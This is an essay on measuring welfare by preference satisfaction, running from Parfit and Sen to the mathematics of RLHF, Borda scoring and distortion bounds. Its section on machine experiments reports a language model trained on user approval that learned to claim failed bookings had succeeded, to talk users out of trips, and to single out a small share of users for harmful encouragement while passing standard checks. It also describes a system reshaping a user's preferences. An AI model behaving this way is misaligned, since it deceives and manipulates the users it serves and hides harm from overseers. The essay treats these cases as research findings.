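Evidence that people often choose badly concerns only the second factor. Manski and Sheshinski illustrate this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease. People's choices changed sharply when the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. But both responses saved 200 of 600 people on average, so a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by choosing either.

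Suppose that each of two treatments either works for a patient or doesn't. A planner knows that treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%, but not which patients benefit from which, or how well they choose. If she requires everyone to take A, 60% recover. If she lets them choose, anywhere from 10% to 100% could recover, so she can't tell whether to intervene even though she knows both success rates. All patients recover if each responds to at least one treatment and picks one that works. Only 10% recover if that is the share who respond to both treatments and everyone else picks one that doesn't work for them.

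The answer depends on how much people differ as well as on how well they reason. Suppose every patient responds to exactly one treatment, and chooses correctly with probability α but otherwise picks at random. The share who recover under free choice is then

α + ½(1 − α).

If A works for 60% of patients and B for the other 40%, free choice is better than requiring A, provided α is above 0.2. The planner should therefore let patients choose even if they do so thoughtlessly three-quarters of the time (α = 0.25). If A works for 90% and B for 10%, free choice is better only when α is above 0.8.

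Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely have the knowledge they need. People's choices alone can't supply it, because a mistake and an unusual preference can lead to the same choice. If a patient refuses a treatment that would add two years to her life, she may have misunderstood the leaflet, or she may hate hospitals. Asking her can help show which is true, if she answers honestly.

Manski and Sheshinski's argument is strongest against planners who claim to have found the best policy. It doesn't show that free choice is usually better, and they don't say that it is. They review research in which statistical formulas predict illness better than doctors do, even when the doctors have extra information. But better predictions don't always lead to better decisions, because a decision also depends on what the patient values. One American guideline recommends more than routine monitoring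 when a woman's predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. A doctor who estimates a 2% risk as 5% will still follow the right course, while one who makes the much smaller error of estimating a 1.8% risk as 1.6% won't.

### How this relates to Goodhart's law

A's false report of 20 was an example of adversarial Goodhart. The bird survey doesn't belong to that type, because the people who took part had no obvious way to gain from a false answer. Random errors in such surveys lead to regressional Goodhart. The failure to respond to quantity is closer to extremal Goodhart, because hypothetical offers match real payments quite well for strawberries but may not for something as unfamiliar as birds in distant ponds. The resemblance is loose, though, because in extremal Goodhart the search for a high score pushes the planner out of the familiar range, while here she started outside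 it by asking about something nobody buys. Social pressure also fits the adversarial type poorly, since a frightened person may be trying to deceive the neighbours and have no interest in the planner's total.

When satisfying a true preference does a person no good, the failure can look like causal Goodhart. People whose wishes come true are usually better off, because they enjoy the results. A planner who grants Parfit's wish for the stranger satisfies his preference without giving him that benefit, much as sending people to choir practice doesn't make them healthy. Mistaken preferences resemble regressional Goodhart if people overrate or underrate options by chance. Malicious preferences don't clearly fit any of the four types. The sadist's gain may be real and the planner may have measured it perfectly, in which case the objection is to the total itself.

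These comparisons with Goodhart's law all assume that welfare is something other than the satisfaction of preferences. On a pure preference view, Parfit did benefit from the stranger's recovery, and a planner who counts that benefit makes no error. The same view implies that the man who counts blades of grass is doing well, and that the tormentor is doing even better if his desires are stronger. Defenders of the view can accept this or add a filter, but they can't call the filter a correction to the measurement. They can still object to A's report of 20, which is false on any theory of welfare.

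## Raising the total by changing what people want

A planner can raise the total by changing what people want, even if nobody lies or is mistaken about their own wishes. A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, so she can change either the world or the preference. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the example of Ann, who has a banana but would prefer an apple. The planner could bring Ann an apple or get her to prefer bananas. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, neither method is better in itself, and the planner should use whichever produces more satisfaction for the money.

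The formula in the first section gave each person i one utility uᵢ(s) for each option s, because we assumed that choosing an option doesn't affect the preferences by which people judge it. Without that assumption, we need to write uᵢ(s | t) for the value of option s to person i by the preferences she would have if the planner chose t. Take the government from the first section, which can either build a hospital or run a campaign to talk people out of wanting one, and suppose everybody has the same utilities.

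| Preferences used | Hospital | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have now, and would keep if the hospital opened | 8 | 2 |
| Those they would have after the campaign | 5 | 9 |

The hospital scores higher on people's present preferences, but the campaign scores higher on the preferences it would create. A government that maximises the satisfaction it expects afterwards will run the campaign, because it expects 9 from the campaign and 8 from the hospital. It maximises the sum of uᵢ(s | s), so it judges each option by the preferences that option would produce.

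Comparing the 8 with the 9 requires a common scale for people's preferences before and after the campaign. Their choices among gambles can't supply one, for the same reason they can't supply one for two different people. If we rescale each row of the table to run from 0 to 1, the hospital and the campaign each score 1 by the preferences people would have if that option were chosen, so they tie.

### Earlier and later preferences

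Parfit shows why we can't measure welfare by whatever preferences people actually end up with. Suppose he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will be glad of whichever he chooses. If only his actual preferences count, reading is better if he reads and the party is better if he goes, so each choice would have been better than the other. Each choice can also be worse than the other, as when someone longs to be a poet as long as he isn't one, but would hate it as soon as he was.

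Parfit's solution is to judge each evening by the preferences he would have during it and how strong they would be. If he would be mildly glad to be at the party and very glad to be reading, reading gives him the better evening. This is the sum of uᵢ(s | s) applied to one person.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends this approach with the case of someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. If we judged by her present desires, her usual dull dinner would be better for her. Heathwood also describes a much less attractive case, in which a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, together with a drug that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. You would then have more of what you wanted than you ever will otherwise. Heathwood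 concludes that the new life would be better for you, though he admits that he would turn it down and doesn't think it irrational to do so.

A person can consistently hold that view about her own life, since she may care about things besides her own welfare. But a planner who always maximises total welfare has to give the drug to everyone if it works as described and is cheap enough.

When preferences change over time, there are further possible standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At the start, each showing is worth −100 to him. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each showing is then worth 100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 by either set of preferences, and the system runs for ten days.

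| Preferences used | Show nothing | Show conspiracies every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bob's on each day | 0 | 800 |
| Start and end, added together | 0 | 0 |

The system could reasonably judge each day by Bob's preferences on that day, since he is the one living through it. It would then lose 100 on the first day and gain 100 on each of the other nine, so it would convert him. Any run longer than two days would have the same result. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two sets of preferences where the change is permanent. If average satisfaction after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change, because the steady gain eventually outweighs the one-off loss.

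Shortening the system's time horizon doesn't always help. A system that maximises only today's welfare won't accept the loss of 100 needed to convert Bob, but it may show people clickbait, which they enjoy today but which makes them trust its recommendations less tomorrow.

Using Bob's starting preferences protects him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will turn him back into one if he ever loses interest. Adding his first and last preferences together gives a tie, which a slight change in either scale would break. One could also count only the preferences he would have whatever the system does, but in this example he has none about conspiracy theories.

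Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences Bob could come to have, which leaves only doing nothing. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and the cautious standard would forbid those lessons too. Most people would treat the two cases differently, so they must be relying on something that isn't in the numbers.

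The problem also affects the Pareto condition, on which Harsanyi's theorem depends. Suppose everyone values option x at 6 today and option y at 5, but x leads to preferences that the planner can satisfy only to a level of 2 next year, and y to preferences that she can satisfy to a level of 10. The two-year totals are 8 and 15, so she chooses y even though everybody now prefers x. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, point out that long-run maximisers will often do this, and they think the Pareto condition isn't compelling when applied to each choice separately. Their view is convincing if y is a tax that pays for schools, but less so if next year's 10 comes from a campaign like the one against the hospital.

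### Parfit's daily injection

In Parfit's best-known case of this kind, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all the supplies you need. Neither the injection nor the desire is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The rest of your day will be the same as before.

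You would probably refuse, and if he injected you anyway, you would probably keep wishing he hadn't. But suppose we add up your desires according to their strength, as Parfit's "summative" theories do. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your daily regret about being an addict has a strength of 3, each day adds 7 to your welfare, or about 2,550 a year. A planner who believed this would give the whole population the most addictive harmless drug she could find.

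One possible reply is to ignore desires that people would rather not have. Tomasik (2006) makes a similar suggestion in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, where he says that a drug addict's wish to be free of a craving can override the craving, or at least compete with it. Parfit considers ignoring all unwanted desires and rejects the idea. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, and would also rather not have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be suffering. If we ignored every unwanted desire, we would have to say that great pain isn't bad for her. Tomasik's milder version avoids this if it only reduces the weight of unwanted desires, but then a strong enough craving can still outweigh the addict's wish to be free of it.

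Parfit prefers "global" theories, which count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would rather not be an addict, whether or not he injected you, so the injections don't make your life better. Your desires for the drug each morning don't count separately, because you have already taken them into account in forming your view of the whole.

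Heathwood objects that it is hard to say which desires are global, since this morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it, so the injections must be pleasant. The drug then seems less like an addiction and more like a morning coffee that you look forward to and always get. Your regret might resemble the guilt of someone whose strict religious upbringing taught her to disapprove of innocent pleasures.

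This makes the injections seem much less bad, but it isn't obvious that they are good in proportion to the strength of the desire. Few people would think their lives would go far better if they craved their morning coffee ten times as much, even if they were sure to get it.

Parfit's second argument for global theories applies the repugnant conclusion to a single life. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. If each superb year is worth 100 and each drab year is worth 0.1, the drab life has the larger sum after 50,000 years, but Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better for him. Heathwood replies with a chain of small steps. A life twice as long and 95% as good at each moment seems better, and repeating the change seems to improve it again. After 135 steps, each year is worth less than a thousandth of its original value.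 Someone who prefers every step will either end up with a global preference for the drab life or have circular preferences. So a global theory doesn't clearly avoid the repugnant conclusion for anyone who accepts all the steps.

### Trading in one life for another

Global theories give Parfit's answer about the injections because you would regret being an addict either way. But a stronger drug could change your global preferences too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Richard Arneson. He imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only things that are easy to get, such as casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also raise his lifetime desire satisfaction.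 After taking it he would be pleased with his new life as a whole, so he would have a global preference for whichever life he had.

Arneson uses the case against desire theories in general. If welfare is the satisfaction of desire, people have a reason to want whatever is easiest to get. Someone who is trying to cure a disease and fails has many frustrated desires, and a pill that made her want to watch television instead would seem to do her good. A desire theorist can reply that ambitious desires are stronger or more numerous, so that satisfying half of them may be worth more than satisfying all of a television viewer's. That may often be true, but it depends on the numbers, and a strong enough pill would reverse it. (The easily pleased digital minds described earlier would raise the total in a similar way.)

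The political philosopher John Rawls made a related complaint in 1982. He argued that if satisfaction is all that matters, people must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever doing so seems likely to bring more of it. He called such people "bare persons". On this view, loving Sam is just one source of satisfaction, and Arneson should leave him as soon as he finds a better one. Some utilitarians will answer that people who thought like this would be unhappy spouses, so they do better not to think about the total at all. That is a good reason for Arneson not to look for pills, but it doesn't explain why taking one would be bad for him.

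Another answer is that Arneson's life with the pill and his life without it are too different to compare. Arneson notes that, if so, we should be neither glad nor sad for the sake of a friend who took such a pill by accident. We would also have no reason, for her sake, to stop somebody from slipping it to her.

Zinke imagines an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates extremely strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. People might object that they strongly want their preferences left alone, but the machine can remove that preference first. Zinke thinks connecting everybody would be wrong, or at least not obviously right, although it would maximise the satisfaction of the people who exist.

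Zinke doesn't conclude that changing people's preferences is always wrong. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, you might try to interest her in painting. If one partner wants a honeymoon by the sea, the other wants the mountains, and they can afford only one trip, it would help if one of them came to share the other's preference. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have where we can, and change them only where we can't. But she doubts that a pure preference utilitarian can justify this rule, because its appeal seems to come from the value of autonomy, and the only value in the theory is preference satisfaction.

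### Sour grapes and deprivation

People also adjust their preferences without a planner's help. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to argue that a utilitarian who takes the fox's preferences as given has to say that the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster called such preferences adaptive and attributed them to an unconscious process that reduces the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasted this process with deliberately changing one's own desires, as a Stoic does when he trains himself not to care about wealth.

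Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied a similar idea to poverty and the treatment of women. Sen wrote that people in lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. He discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called their health bad or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived. A planner who relied on the survey answers would have spent the medical budget on the widowers.

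Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think of themselves as citizens with rights. If the programme made them dissatisfied before they got clean water, it left their preferences less satisfied. A planner who maximised preference satisfaction would then have had a reason to cancel it.

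These examples don't prove that the women's preferences had adapted. A widow may know that she is ill but see no point in telling an official, which would be a case of the false reporting described in the previous section. The planner needs to know whether a preference is hidden or no longer exists, because a safer way of asking would reveal only a hidden one.

Sen and Nussbaum concluded that policymakers should look at what people are able to do and be, including whether they can eat adequately, move about freely and take part in politics. A planner who does this can't ignore malnutrition just because the malnourished don't complain. But somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and that decision can't be based on preferences alone.

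### Limits on which preferences count

Anyone who wants to keep counting preferences can restrict which ones count. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, takes up a model for this from the philosopher Brian Barry. In discussions of population, some people say they are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Similarly, one can be in favour of satisfying the desires people have but neutral about giving them new desires and satisfying those. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists several versions of this view, all meant to stop the satisfaction of a new desire from making up for the frustration of an old one.

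The simplest version counts only the preferences that exist now. It rules out the campaign, the pill and the machine, because people don't currently want them. But it also counts against Heathwood's unfamiliar cuisine, and it gives full weight to preferences shaped by deprivation. If the village women want only what they have, then by this rule educating them does nothing for them. The protection also lasts only until somebody breaks the rule. Once the government has run its campaign, people no longer want the hospital, so the next government would follow the rule by not building one.

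A second version counts only the preferences people would have whatever the planner chose. This version handles pain badly. Suppose an operation would leave a newborn in agony next week. The baby will want the agony to stop only if the operation goes ahead, so this version ignores that desire. It would count an adult's standing wish to avoid pain, but a newborn probably has no such wish.

An asymmetric version counts the frustration of new desires but gives no credit for satisfying them. The newborn's agony now counts against the operation. But suppose a child learns to love music and over her life attends 99 of the 100 concerts she most wants to hear. Only the missed concert counts, as a loss, so the rule implies that she would have been better off without the taste. The rule also favours an upbringing that leaves a child wanting as little as possible.

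One could instead give new satisfactions some credit but require a large gain before they outweigh an old attachment. That allows the music lessons and rules out leaving Sam for a slightly more satisfying life. The rule is less useful against a maximiser, who will look for the pill with the largest effect. If satisfaction has no upper limit, a strong enough pill will produce a gain above any fixed threshold.

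Zinke's rule of satisfying existing preferences where possible has a problem that Elster and Sen would recognise. A planner may be unable to get a girl into school because her father and the local officials refuse to allow it. Under the rule, the planner should then change somebody's preferences, and the girl's will usually be the easiest to change. To avoid that result, the planner has to decide whose preferences ought to change, and the total gives no basis for that decision.

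Elster discounts preferences that people didn't form autonomously. This seems to explain why a drug in the water supply is worse than a good argument, even if both leave people wanting the same thing. But nobody chooses their hunger, their native language or the religion of their childhood, and it would be strange to ignore a person's wish to eat or to speak to her neighbours in her own language. Similarly, someone who loses the use of his legs might, over several years and without ever deciding to, stop caring about mountaineering and come to love chess. This is close to what happens to the fox, but it would be arrogant to tell him that his enjoyment of chess doesn't count.

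Even when a preference clearly isn't autonomous, the planner can't just delete it. If she ignores a widow's statement that she is content, she still needs a figure for how much the widow would gain from treatment. She might use what the widow would want if she had grown up with better prospects, but that requires guessing about a very different life.

### Experiments with machines

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods build in one of these standards without anyone deciding on it. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks means judging each day by the user's preferences on that day. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to judging it by their preferences at the end. Both standards can reward a system for changing what the user wants. This part of their paper is theoretical, and its examples are small models like the one about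 Bob.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user's tastes shift. Each item is a number, and the user starts with a taste for 0.2. Her current taste is a weighted average of 0.2 and everything she has seen. After each of 100 items, she says whether she would have liked a higher or a lower number, and the recommender moves a step in that direction. They tried 100,000 step sizes and scored each one by how close the recommendations came to her current taste.

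The measure for choosing a step size had one mistake. It weighted her original taste as heavily as 50 items of content, when the true weight was only 5, so it underestimated how easily her taste would change. Across all the step sizes, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the step size with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539.

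The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring formula, 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between an item and the user's taste. An exact match scores 100,000, a miss of 0.01 scores about 9,100 and a miss of 0.1 scores only about 100, so a few near-perfect recommendations can make up most of the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe satisfaction as closeness to the user's original taste, but their formula uses the user's current taste. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when a designer misjudges how much people will change, not that a recommender gains by making people easier to please. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

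Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that had already had safety training and trained it further, over several rounds, to earn approval from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points and covered four uses: talking about personal problems, booking travel, getting advice on a risky decision, and discussing politics.

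A preference can be satisfied by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the booking conversations illustrate the difference. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but turned to talking users out of the trips it couldn't book.

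In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with these users at 2%. A planner who sees only the total or average across all users could miss the harm too.

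All the users in the experiment were simulated, and some behaved oddly. In the conversations about risky decisions, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that users who made that choice had a good experience, a setup they admit is unrealistic. Much of what the model learned elsewhere was to agree with people, which satisfies a preference they already have. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, the training became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour. So they found that the model could influence a single decision, but they didn't test the slow reshaping of someone's tastes that Carroll and colleagues describe.

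In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The conversations changed people's stated opinions, and training the models for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results resolve one doubt about the simulations, which was whether talking to a machine can change what real people say they favour. But the researchers told the models to persuade, so the study doesn't show how often a system that was only trying to satisfy people would change their minds instead.

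## Estimating the total from pairwise comparisons

People can often say which of two options they prefer even when they can't say how much each is worth to them. Developers of language models collect much of their feedback as comparisons because choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each one. But total welfare depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which a comparison shows only indirectly.

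Suppose 60% of people value option x at 0.1 and option y at 0, while 40% value y at 0.9 and x at 0. The average utility is 0.06 for x and 0.36 for y, so y's total is six times as large. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, x wins 60% of the comparisons. It would still win 60% if the 40% valued y at 0.01, so we can't tell from such comparisons that y is better, however many we collect.

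### What mistakes reveal

People don't always choose the option they prefer, and they slip more often when two options are close. The usual description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance of choosing x over y = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as β grows people make fewer mistakes.

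| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Comparisons that x wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 43% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 44% |
| 16.1 | 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| 30 | practically zero | 57% |
| no mistakes | zero | 60% |

At β = 4.6, the 60% who slightly prefer x choose it only 61% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer y choose it 98% of the time, so y correctly wins. As β rises, the 60% choose x more reliably, while the 40% have little room to become more reliable. When β reaches 10 ln 5, or about 16.1, the 60% choose x five times out of six, which is enough to give x half of all comparisons. Above that value, x wrongly wins.

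Noisy answers therefore contain information that perfect answers lack. When β is small, x's share of the wins is approximately

½ + (β/4) × (average utility of x − average utility of y),

so counting wins does the same job as adding up utilities. At β = 1 this gives 42.5%, close to the true 43.1%. At larger values the curve σ flattens out, and a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

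Mistakes help us estimate the total only if their frequency depends on the gap between the options. If everyone pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the gap, x would win 58% of comparisons, and its victory would be as misleading as before.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same β. Choices depend only on β times the utility gap, so a careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. If the 60% had a β of 20 and the 40% a β of 2, x would win 59% of comparisons, although nobody's utilities had changed. Assuming a common β is thus an interpersonal comparison, much like treating every just-noticeable difference in pleasure as the same amount of welfare.

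### How a language model learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already write and that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. They show people a prompt with two answers and record which one each person chooses.

They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score r. They choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under one Bradley–Terry model, by maximising the sum of

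log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all the comparisons. If y beats x 63% of the time, as in the example at β = 4.6, the fitted score for y is higher by ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.5. No actual person has these scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe them as the utilities of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, while penalising it for drifting from where it started. They maximise

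average reward − λ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the discussion of heavy tails, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists several purposes for the penalty, including preserving a variety of answers and preventing the model from exploiting faults in the reward. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If x and y start at 50% each and y's score is higher by 0.5, y's share rises to about 62% when λ is 1 and to more than 99% when λ is 0.1.

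(Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model without fitting a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that in their setting it leads to the same result.)

### Why this amounts to Borda scoring

Without the penalty, the language model would always produce the answer with the highest fitted score. The properties of the fit determine which answer that is. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the same pool. Let μ(y) be the share of the pool that consists of answer y, and p(x, y) the proportion of comparisons that x wins against y. With unlimited data, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every answer x,

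Σ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) p(x, y),

where both sums run over all the answers y. In other words, the fitted scores have to reproduce each answer's overall share of wins. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a larger share of wins always gets a higher score.

An answer's share of wins is its Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Gölz and colleagues attribute the connection between Borda scores and RLHF to a 2023 paper by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

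An option's Borda score depends on which other options it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

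Answer 2 has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda score if answer 3 makes up 2% of the pool and the other two share the rest equally. But if answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 has the highest score. This happens because answer 2 beats answer 1 only very narrowly, while answer 1 beats answer 3 57% of the time and answer 2 beats it only 52% of the time. So even with unlimited data, which answer scores highest can depend on how common a third answer is in the pool.

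Borda scoring can also favour an answer that few people feel strongly about. In another of their examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, but the medium one, with an average of 1, has the highest Borda score. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so a model trained with a substantial penalty would hardly favour it, but a model trained without a penalty would always choose it.

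Shirali and colleagues found similar disagreements when they inferred scores for Republicans, Democrats and others from a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. The answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, and a modest change in the pool of alternatives produced a different winner. This shows that real opinions can have the required pattern, though not that any deployed model has gone wrong in this way.

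One reason to target the average is that comparisons can determine each type's scores only up to a constant. Adding 10 to all of type A's scores changes none of its choices, but it can change which type is worst off. A planner who maximises the lowest score in the table above picks answer 3, but she picks answer 2 after adding 10 to type A's scores. Answer 2 has the highest average either way. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. The argument is about what comparisons can support, so someone with independent evidence about who is badly off can reasonably ignore it.

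### How much utility is lost

Shirali and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably learn the average from anonymous comparisons. Gölz and colleagues ask how much this costs. They define the distortion of a method as

(average utility of the best option) ÷ (average utility the method delivers),

taken in the worst case over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

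Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6, and 38% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 62% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.3. The average is 0.38 for a and about 0.19 for each of the others. But a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority chooses it reliably while the majority often chooses it by mistake. Everyone is indifferent among the other options, so those comparisons are even too. If we adjust the shares slightly to make every comparison exactly even, the data look like coin tosses, whichever option is a. If there are many options, any method will probably fail to pick a and achieve only about half the possible average utility.

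Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case of this kind has a distortion of

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The example approaches this limit as the majority's preferences get weaker and the minority gets smaller. Several comparisons from the same person could in principle give a away, because someone who chooses it once is likely to choose it again. But the same bound still applies to a wide class of methods, including RLHF.

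One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, can match the bound. It replaces fitted scores with a lottery over answers that wins at least half the time against any other lottery. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all by the same margin, it picks each a third of the time.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. For any person whose utilities lie between 0 and 1,

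(chance of choosing x over y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u(x) − (σ(β) − ½)u(y).

The inequality still holds after averaging over people and over the lottery's answers. Let x be the Nash lottery and y the best option. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The best option's average is therefore at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times the lottery's, and this factor equals the unavoidable distortion.

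Borda scoring has a weaker guarantee because its winner only has to do well against the pool as a whole, not against the best option directly. Gölz and colleagues therefore use the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

| β | Unavoidable, and achieved by the Nash method | Upper bound for Borda scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

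The true worst case for Borda scoring may be lower than the figure in the last column, but it is always worse than the Nash method's. For large β it is at least about β, twice the Nash method's. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of β, assuming that people choose the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time. They consider a worst case of 2.34 quite reasonable.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where the scale puts zero. Adding 1 to every value would turn averages of 0.02 and 0.01 into 1.02 and 1.01, which would lower the distortion from 2 to about 1.01, though people would make all the same choices. A distortion of 2 can therefore mean a small loss among options that are all nearly worthless, or a large one, as in the example with averages of 0.38 and 0.19.

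### What the limit on drift changes

The bounds for Borda scoring apply when there is no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point. When there is a limit, the fair comparison is with the best model within that limit. The Nash method's guarantee still holds under this limit, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β.

This example comes from Gölz and colleagues, with figures filled in for β = 10. One person in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The best answer is c, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the limit on drift prevents the model from producing it much more often. The model can still move freely between a, whose average utility is 0.1, and b, whose average is 0.0002.

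If people compared a with b directly, a would win 73% of the time. Suppose, though, that nearly every comparison involves c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins 2.5 times in 10,000 and a wins 2.2 times, because b has a few enthusiasts. The reward model therefore scores b higher than a, and a model trained hard enough within the limit will produce b almost every time. Average utility is then about 500 times lower than it could have been. The Nash method avoids this because it compares lotteries that the limit allows, which here means comparing a with b.

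This is an extreme case, because it requires a and b each to make up less than about one in 21,000 of the answers people compare, while the starting model produces hardly anything else. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, which shares an author (Nika Haghtalab) with the earlier paper, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. For a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, it finds that the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to β × B, where B limits how far an answer's probability in the comparisons can differ from its probability under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale. If people compare answers drawn from the starting model, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as the Nash method's does. The exponential result is therefore much less of a concern if developers collect comparisons from the model they are about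 to train, but reusing comparisons of another model's answers would be riskier.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers form the pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that if developers don't draw the two answers independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. They apply the same point to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices. The leaderboard includes new and highly ranked models in more pairs than other models. Gölz and colleagues don't claim that its current ranking is wrong.

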